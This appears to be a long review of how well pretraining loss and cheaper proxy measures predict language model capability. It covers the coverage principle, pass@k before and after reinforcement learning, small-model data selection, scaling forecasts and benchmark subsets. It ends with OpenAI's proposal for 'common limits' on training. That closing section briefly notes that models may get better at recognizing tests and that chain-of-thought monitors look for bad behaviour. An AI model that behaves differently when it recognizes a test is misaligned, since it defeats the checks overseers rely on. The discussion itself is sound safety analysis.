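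To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The more text a model had seen, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised the loss more in models that had seen more text. Suppose three successive checkpoints have losses of 3.00, 2.90 and 2.85, and the same fine-tuning adds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The final losses are 3.05, 3.00 and 3.05, so the middle checkpoint is the best to tune, even though the last has the lowest base loss. Gentler fine-tuning raises the loss less, but it also teaches the model less.

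Shen and colleagues' mathematics run ended at 200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the thousands OLMo-1B had seen, which may be why longer pretraining always helped in their run. Springer and colleagues did not see OLMo-1B's decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and it is unknown whether it would appear with more training.

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a more general reason why loss can mislead. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the model has already produced, so, like best-of-N sampling, it needs good answers to turn up within a limited number of samples, N. The paper therefore measures how much of the good text a model makes reasonably likely:

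coverage failure at N = probability that p(y) / q(y) ≥ N

Coverage failure at 100 is the share of whole answers y drawn from the data whose true probability p(y) is at least 100 times q(y), the probability the model gives them. The paper proves that low coverage failure is sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed and, in general, necessary.

The excess loss depends on the same ratio. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the data's answers, while coverage failure is the share of answers for which ln(p/q) is at least ln N. A low average limits how many answers can lie that far out, which gives the bound

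coverage failure at N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

for any N above e. To see why, call the coverage failure c and sort the answers into those the model misses and all the rest. The missed answers have a true probability of c, and the model gives them at most c/N. Sorting answers into groups can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL ≥ c × ln N + (1 − c) × ln(1 − c) ≥ c × ln N − c = c × ln(N/e)

The bound is loose. With a KL divergence of 3 nats per answer and N = 100, it guarantees only that the model misses at most 83% of answers. Two invented models, both with a KL divergence of 3 nats, show how much can vary within that limit. Model A gives every good answer a probability too low by a factor of e³, or about 20. Model B is exact on 70% of questions, but on the other 30% it gives every good answer a probability too low by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table assumes that all the answers in the data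 are good.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats per answer) | 3 | 3 |
| Coverage failure at N = 10 | 100% | 30% |
| Coverage failure at N = 100 | 0% | 30% |
| Questions solved in 1 attempt | 5% | 70% |
| Questions solved in 10 attempts | 40% | 70% |
| Questions solved in 100 attempts | 99% | 70% |

Model A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, although B looks far better to a user who asks once. A produces a good answer to every question about once in 20 attempts, so training has good answers to reinforce. On its weak questions, B would need about 22,000 attempts to produce one. Both models have the same loss, so the loss doesn't reflect this difference.

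The bound also tends to weaken as answers get longer, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the excess loss on each token. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 10 nats for a 1,000-token one. At N = 100, the bound on coverage failure is 28% for the shorter answer and more than 100% for the longer one, which is no limit.

Coverage failure can stay constant as answers get longer, even though KL divergence grows. Suppose a model is exact on 99% of answers but loses 0.1 nats per token on the other 1%, which involve something it never learned. Lengthening the answers from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the KL divergence from 0.1 to 1 nat, while coverage failure at N = 100 stays at 1%. If the model instead lost 0.01 nats per token on every answer, the same increase in length would raise coverage failure from 0 to 100%.

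Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training tends towards the better of these cases if some setting of the model's parameters matches the data exactly. For example, if a coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, a sample of 500 tosses contains no heads 61% of the time. A model fitted to a sample with no heads gives heads a probability of zero, so its KL divergence is infinite, yet it misses only 0.1% of outcomes. In the paper's experiments with a graph puzzle, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length while coverage failure did not. Coverage also predicted success over many attempts better than the KL divergence did, and it sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving.

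The principle is hard to apply directly to real text because nobody knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the training data contains good answers. If only 10% of the data's answers to a question are correct, the share of questions a model fails can be ten times its coverage failure on the data.

### Predicting gains from repeated attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a practical substitute for coverage. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

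*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared base models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Models that scored higher before reinforcement learning generally scored higher after it, on both school and competition problems. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised a 1-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed to improve.

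On the competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter one before and after reinforcement learning, but did not improve more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining did increase its improvement. The base model predicted to score highest after reinforcement learning may therefore differ from the one predicted to improve most.

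Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested forecasts made one stage later, after supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B in many ways, applied reinforcement learning to each version and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the final accuracy.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Forecast from pass@1 | Forecast from held-out loss | Forecast from pass@64 |
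|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training on one dataset | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of training on one dataset | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of dataset | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of dataset | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Loss predicts well here because it is measured on worked solutions from the same source as the fine-tuning examples. Repeated training on those examples kept raising first-attempt accuracy, but it eventually raised held-out loss too, and the models with higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning. Held-out loss, which OpenAI did not use to choose InstructGPT's checkpoint, can therefore be a useful warning that reinforcement learning will help a model less. It can't be compared across datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out text and these texts differ in difficulty.

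Neither forecast would have helped much with Qwen3 models, which reached nearly the same accuracy however Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned them. Sampling 64 long answers to every question also takes a lot of compute, which is one reason to look for less demanding tests, such as loss on expert solutions.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How well any measurement of the base model predicts the tuned model depends partly on what reinforcement learning does. If it only makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably, which researchers call sharpening, the base model's coverage limits what the tuned model can do. The tuned model can exceed that limit if reinforcement learning adds abilities.

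Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for sharpening. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt per question, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved and found sound reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve.

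Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a question once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on the question can't raise that figure, but it still narrows the model's range of solutions. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

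They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. This suggests that training can add new abilities, but a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

Bansal and colleagues blame the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. In their experiments, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but when applied after supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. However, their tests allowed many more attempts, and a base model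 that is behind at 32 attempts could be ahead at several hundred.

Part of the dispute is about how to distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but by Yue and colleagues' test the rise in pass@256 would count as a small expansion. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened the model's preference for correct moves it already favored. On hard puzzles it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. A move with a probability just under 5% still has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 14 attempts.

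Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of tuning depends on the base model. A model that sometimes produces complete solutions can learn to produce them reliably, but one that can do each step and never combines them gets no reward to learn from. In tests on three small models, some checkpoints that carried out every step reliably failed to improve until a little supervised training on combined steps led them to succeed occasionally. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) supports this emphasis on the base model. Across 18 runs from two base models, independent runs tended to fix the same problems, and which problems they fixed depended on the base model.

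*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning from hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but makes it lose the ability to solve some easier ones. A forecaster who looks only at the average score could miss both changes. If a base model never succeeds, pass@k is zero whether the model can't do a necessary step or can do every step but can't combine them, although the second problem may take much less training to fix.

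## Whether cheaper tests predict capability better

General loss takes few resources to measure, but it averages over text that may have nothing to do with the task a developer cares about. Running the task itself can take many more resources, and the scores don't distinguish between models while they all still perform at chance. Several tests fall between these two. They may predict capability better than loss, depending on whether the developer is choosing training data, forecasting the results of a large training run, or ranking existing models.

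### Choosing training data with small models

A laboratory choosing between text collections usually has enough compute to train only small models on each. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models' results identify the better collection. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections, with 100 training tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the small models' results favoured the same collection as the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is their term for the share of pairs where the two agreed, and guessing would give 50%.

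Ranking the collections by the scores of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so each small run used about 2% as much compute as a large one. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. Across repeats of the largest runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation on most tests was as high as 2 percentage points for some collections, so the tests may not reliably show which of two similar collections is better.

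Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling curves to results from several small model sizes. For the same compute, none led to better decisions than comparing collections at a single size. A curve can in principle show that one collection will overtake another at a larger size, which a single-size comparison cannot, but errors in the fitted curves probably cancelled that advantage.

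Changing the measurement helped more. The researchers averaged the probability that a small model gave to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of counting right answers. With 0.01% of the large model's compute, this correctly predicted which of a pair would be more accurate for more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval. The summed probability of all the options, right and wrong, also worked well, perhaps because a model gives plausible wrong answers a high probability only if its training data covered the subject. Measures that penalize probability on wrong answers did worse on several tests when the small models used little compute, but tended to do better than the other measures as the small models' compute approached the large model's.

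### Signal and noise

Some benchmarks are much better guides to data quality than others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain the difference with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation of the scores at a run's last few checkpoints / their average

Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 36% on a benchmark, with an average of 33%, and a typical model's score fluctuates by 0.6 points near the end of training. The signal is the range of scores divided by the average (6/33, or 0.18), and the noise is the fluctuation divided by the average (0.6/33, or 0.018), so their ratio is 10. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

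A longer benchmark can be worse than a shorter one. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by their ratio of signal to noise. Using only the top 16 gave a higher ratio than the full exam and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, such as wrong answer keys, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with the loss on its correct answers, measured in bits per byte. The table shows the effect on some benchmarks. Decision accuracy here measures how well 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter ones.

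| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
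| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy uses the same measure at both sizes, so the 90% for mathematics is how often small models correctly predicted which large model would have the lower loss on the solutions, not which would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues compared both kinds of prediction on two mathematics tests. Their small models were right more than 80% of the time about which large model would give the right answer a higher probability, but close to chance about which would be more accurate. Models with 1 billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their accuracy ranking may be mostly noise, in which case no test could predict it.

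Developers already use these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes using substitute measures for experiments on models with up to 1 billion parameters, adding questions to noisy benchmarks, and removing the noisiest benchmarks.

### Loss on worked solutions

For reasoning tasks, the choice of text matters as much as the choice of measure. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models are poor at predicting many answer keys because the keys contain formatting, such as "Final Answer:", that is rare in pretraining text. Its method, rBridge, instead measures loss on reasoning written by a frontier model. Across five reasoning benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss was about 75% lower on this reasoning than on the answer keys, which suggests the reasoning was closer to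 the model's training data.

rBridge also gives more weight to tokens about which the frontier model was confident:

rBridge loss on a token = −ln(small model's probability) × weight

The weight is the frontier model's probability for the token, rescaled so that the least probable token has a weight of 0 and the most probable has a weight of 1. Suppose a solution has only two tokens, "Thus", to which the frontier model gave a probability of 0.3, and "9", to which it gave 0.99. Model A has a loss of 3.0 on "Thus" and 0.5 on "9", and model B has losses of 1.0 and 1.5. B has the lower ordinary loss, with an average of 1.25 against 1.75. A does better under rBridge, because "Thus" has a weight of 0 and only the loss on "9" counts.

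Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the DataDecide collections with models of up to 98 million parameters. It ranked 80.8% of pairs of collections correctly, and other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match that accuracy. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Arkil Patel and colleagues reached more than 85% with even less compute by counting how often the solution's next token was among a small model's five most probable, giving common tokens more weight. They chose this measure after trying 80 on the same collections, so the result probably overstates its accuracy somewhat.

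| Measure on small models | Text | Cost of one small run, relative to the target run | Target | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 150 million parameters | Ten multiple-choice tests | About 2% | Accuracy on the same tests | About 80% |
| Probability of the right answer | Answers to MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, MBPP and HumanEval | 0.01% | Accuracy on each test | Over 80% |
| rBridge | A frontier model's reasoning | At most about 0.7% | Accuracy on ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA | 80.8% |
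| Weighted top-5 hits | Reasoning by Llama 3.3 70B | About 0.001% | Accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests | Over 85% |

The targets differ, so small differences in the last column mean little. All four results concern models of about 1 billion parameters. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments with small models cannot establish that their conclusions hold at a larger scale. Confirming that they do requires training and testing larger models.

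### When the training settings change the ranking

Most of these experiments use the same training recipe for every collection, but a laboratory would tune the settings of its large run to the data it had chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that changing the settings can reverse the choice of data. When they trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web collection called DCLM, a slightly higher learning rate changed which version looked better, both in loss and on benchmarks.

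They explain the reversal by looking at one training step. With a learning rate of η,

change in validation loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × c

where a measures how far the training text pushes the model in the direction that helps on the validation text, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upward along the step. Suppose a is 1.0 and c is 8 for collection A, and a is 0.9 and c is 2 for collection B. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0096 with A and 0.0089 with B. At 0.1, it falls by 0.06 with A and 0.08 with B, so B now looks better.

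Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a very low learning rate, at which the first term dominates. They compared 23 data recipes on the 125-million-parameter model and on 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. Training the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual raised the rank correlation between the two sizes above 0.95. But they ranked the large models by loss on the Pile, so this shows that small runs can predict loss, which is easier than predicting task scores.

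### Forecasting a larger run

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict how often a model would solve mathematics problems from the probability it gave to reference solutions, the worked answers that come with a benchmark. Their formula is

−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K × (−ln G)^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and the researchers fit ξ, K and κ separately for each number of attempts k. With invented values of ξ = 0, K = 0.1 and κ = 1, raising G from e⁻²⁰ to e⁻¹⁰ raises the pass rate from 13.5% to 36.8%.

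They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They fitted the formula to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicted the pass rate of the target, the checkpoint trained with the most. On GSM8K, the fitted constants stayed about the same even when the fit included only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. With formulas based on compute, or on parameters and tokens, the constants became stable only once the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

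Despite this stability, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of the direct law from compute to pass rate, with slightly lower error for few attempts and slightly higher error for many. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude. The formula also requires G, which is itself a property of the model, so a forecaster has to predict G before the large model exists, and this adds a second source of error.

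It is unclear why the formula works, since most problems have many correct solutions and G covers only one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also ask whether the link would hold if developers optimized for G. A laboratory could raise G by training on text in the style of the reference solutions, without making the model much better at finding its own solutions.

Koh and colleagues used rBridge for a similar forecast. They compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model with checkpoints of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models that had seen the same number of tokens, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion. Across six benchmarks, rBridge scores from the small model predicted the large models' scores with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The small model's accuracy predicted them poorly, and on a set of competition problems it moved in the wrong direction during training. This setup predicts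 only how much a large model will gain from more of the same text. The researchers also applied a fitted curve to a second dataset with little error, but they had the resources to test only one additional dataset.

Patel and colleagues used a model's first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Forecasts from their measures on expert solutions had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for general loss and 5.5 for compute. The measures were the best predictor on only five of the tests, and loss or compute was almost exactly right on two of the others. The curve from the measure to accuracy also doesn't predict the measure's own value at the end of the run. In a separate test, the researchers extrapolated the measure over a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of about 3% of its range.

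Loss on a benchmark's answers is often, but not always, easier to forecast than the usual score. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. Switching from the usual score to loss, measured in bits per byte, reduced the relative error on GSM8K from 38.6% to 5.9% but raised it on SQuAD, a reading test, from 7.6% to 27.8%. The switch helped on 73% of benchmarks.

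### Ranking finished models by how they read an expert's solution

In their main experiment, Patel and colleagues rank reasoning-trained models without running the benchmark in question. In *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (2026), Patel argues that a few expert solutions will always be easier to get than a complete test, which may require human graders or special software.

The method has four steps. First, an expert writes solutions to the benchmark's problems. The experts here were three strong open models, and the researchers kept their solutions even when the final answer was wrong. Second, the candidate model reads each solution without writing anything. At each of the last 1,000 tokens, the researchers record ten measures of its predictions, including the loss, the rank it gave the expert's token, whether that token was among its top 1, 2, 3 or 5 choices, and the entropy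 of its probabilities. Third, they average each measure over the solution in eight ways:

average = Σ (measure × weight) / Σ weight

Some weights are larger for rare tokens, and others are larger where the candidate was uncertain. In the invented example below, the weights are the candidate's entropy at each token.

| Expert's token | Rank in the candidate's predictions | Weight (entropy) | Top-1 hit | Top-5 hit |
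|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| multiply | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| by | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The candidate's first choice matched the expert's on three of the four tokens, but its weighted score is only 0.40 because it missed the one token where the solution could have continued in several ways.

Ten measures, each with eight weightings, give 80 numbers for each model on each benchmark. In the fourth step, a ranker learns a weighted sum of these numbers. It is trained on pairs of models whose scores on other benchmarks are known, to find the weights that most often rank the better model of each pair first.

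The researchers tested 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. In each run, they trained the ranker on four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores | Lowest and highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
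| Loss on web text | 0.36 | 0.25–0.54 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.13–0.55 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 |

The combined ranker clearly did better than loss, but they were compared under the conditions where loss is least reliable. All 18 models have had further training after pretraining, and they come from six families with different training data. We can therefore conclude little from this result about how well loss compares similar base models.

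Overconfidence after tuning may also help explain why rBridge did so badly here after doing well with small base models. Making a model uniformly more confident changes its loss but not the order of its predictions, so token ranks and top-k hits stay the same. But this can't be the whole explanation, because no single measure did well. Even the best of the 80, which the researchers picked after seeing all the scores, reached only 0.62.

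The ranker's advantage also depends on what it learned from other benchmarks. Models that do well on one hard reasoning test tend to do well on others, and 60% of the models ranked were in the ranker's training set. With 80 numbers per model, the ranker could partly have learned to recognize which models are strong. Ranking the models by their average score on the four known benchmarks would help check this, but the paper's main comparison includes only the two loss-based methods.

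The sample is also small. For a single benchmark, a rank correlation of 0.81 among 18 models is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.93. The researchers say they have not tested mixture-of-experts models specifically, or tasks such as open-ended writing and work by agents. A very strong model may also predict the expert's solution less well because it knows a better method.

### Predicting scores from other scores

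If a developer already has some benchmark scores for a model, predicting the others from them may take the least compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public base models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three factors, each a weighted sum of the scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores between models. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming.

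Their method predicts a harder task from these factors with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = α + β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + β₃ × factor 3

Suppose the log-odds of success on some agent task equal −3 + general ability + 0.8 × programming. A model with a general ability of 2 and a programming factor of 0 would score 27%, and one with the same general ability and a programming factor of 1 would score 45%. Within a model family, the factors rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so the factors predict scores across families better than compute does.

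Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. On two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps, the curves accurately predicted GPT-4's results from those of clearly weaker models. These predictions depended heavily on programming scores. The researchers also published some predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they held up well. Predictions published in advance are stronger evidence than a fit to existing results, though today's models and agent tests are far more advanced than GPT-4 and the tests of that time.

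Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied a similar idea to current models. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23% of the table, and found that two factors predicted the missing scores best. The first again tracks general ability, and combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on the same regularity. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search by agents. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.9 points, or 4.6 using only inexpensive benchmarks. For 27 models newer than all the data used to predict their scores, the median error was 4.8 points.

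Half of the predictions miss by more than that, so the method can place a new model roughly but can't separate two models with similar scores. The models range from 1-billion-parameter ones to GPT-5.5, which makes a single general factor look more important than it would among the leading models alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the public scores come from different test settings, and that a predictable benchmark is still worth running because it can show where a model fails.

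### Running part of a benchmark

A developer can also run a small part of the benchmark itself. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that 100 selected questions, less than 1% of those in MMLU, estimate a model's score on a full benchmark to within about 2 points on average. The method uses earlier models' results to find questions that represent the others. Careful selection helps considerably, since 100 random questions would give a standard error of 4.6 points for a model whose true score is 70%.

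More recent work suggests that test questions can be selected more simply. *MINCE* (2026) focuses on how many questions to keep rather than which ones. It cut four benchmarks by 54% to 89% while changing scores by at most 2.6 points. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that choosing a good subset from random ones worked best when full results were available for only a few models, and remained competitive when they were available for thousands.

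Subsets of a benchmark's tasks are better at ranking models than at estimating their full-benchmark scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that a subset with harder or easier tasks can shift and stretch all the scores without changing their order. Suppose two agents would score 40% and 50% on the full benchmark but score 35% and 52% on the subset. The subset ranks them correctly even though both estimates are wrong. Tasks that about half the agents pass are the most useful for ranking. In a standard model of test questions, the information from a task is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. A task with a 50% pass rate therefore gives about five times as much information as one with a 95% pass rate.

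König and colleagues cite evidence that methods based on subsets of benchmark questions fail for the best models. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to find the best model. These methods use past models' results to choose questions that represent the rest, and a model better than all of those past models may succeed and fail on different questions.

### How benchmark scores mislead

Every method that uses benchmark scores, as input or as target, inherits the weaknesses of benchmarks. Scores at chance are useless for comparing small models, and scores near 100% make strong models hard to compare. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and on the scale that Zeng and Papailiopoulos use, it counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. But on a test with 500 questions, that is a difference of five answers, which a few faulty questions could hide or create.

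Contamination can raise a benchmark score as well as lower a loss. Published reference solutions can also end up in training data, and a model that has memorized them will get an excellent score on any measure of how well it predicts them. Using newly written solutions to unpublished problems reduces this risk.

Developers can also train a model for a test without using the test's questions. König and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that newer models' training data increasingly resembles benchmark tasks. A newer model may then score higher than an older one with the same general ability, and a researcher might wrongly credit its architecture. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work linking their second factor to how much a model has practised the kind of task in a benchmark. General loss is harder to improve this way, because practising exam questions does little to help a model predict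 ordinary web pages.

### Which test suits which decision

The evidence favours choosing training data by comparing the probability that small models trained on it give to right answers or worked solutions. The scored text should resemble the large model's intended tasks, and the comparison is worth repeating at more than one learning rate. Loss on general text is a weaker guide because models trained on different data differ in what they can do at the same loss.

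No method is clearly best for forecasting a larger run's capability. If the recipe is fixed and the small models already score above chance, a direct curve from compute to accuracy is simple and about as accurate as the alternatives. Loss on solutions is most useful when accuracy is still at chance, and general loss remains a good check that the run is progressing as expected.

To rank finished models, a developer should run the benchmark, or a good subset of it, if possible. Existing scores on other benchmarks give a rough ranking without further testing. Reading expert solutions makes most sense when a task is too expensive or impractical to run and scores on related tasks are available for learning the weights. If a model is about to undergo reinforcement learning, its pass@k may matter more than its current rank.

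Bits per byte on correct answers, rBridge and the likelihood of reference solutions are among the best alternatives to general loss, but they are also losses, computed from the same next-token probabilities on text chosen for its relevance to the task. For base models, much of the weakness of general loss therefore comes from the text it is averaged over. For tuned models, choosing better text was not enough, and only a combination of several measures, fitted to known scores, ranked them well.

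## Loss as a shared measure of frontier progress

Leading laboratories rarely publish the losses of their own models, because competitors could use the figures to judge their progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs in late 2026, twelve days apart, during a debate about how to slow AI development if safety research falls behind. OpenAI wants loss to be used in deciding when developers should stop and wait. Anthropic considers loss useful but doubts that it is a good basis for a limit on its own.

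### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published first, on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor (or, equivalently, a predictor) on a very large dataset. On this view, progress in AI is mainly progress in compression, and loss measures it directly. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

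The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The table converts the main figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), into perplexities and probabilities. The last column gives the probability a model would have to assign to every correct token to produce the same loss.

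| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The losses fell unevenly between these points. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss, which OpenAI did not match until GPT-5.5. Losses then fell substantially by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

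Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining still produces gains, after a period when most attention went to reinforcement learning. The chart also shows how much OpenAI achieved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 without lowering the loss. Its models learned to reason at length during that period, and most of their other gains also came after pretraining.

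### Common limits

Pachocki's proposal starts from the difficulty of testing for unforeseen abilities. In its central passage (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), Pachocki expects new abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects today's main ways of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognizing tests.

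Under the proposal, developers would first agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. They would then set a series of common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

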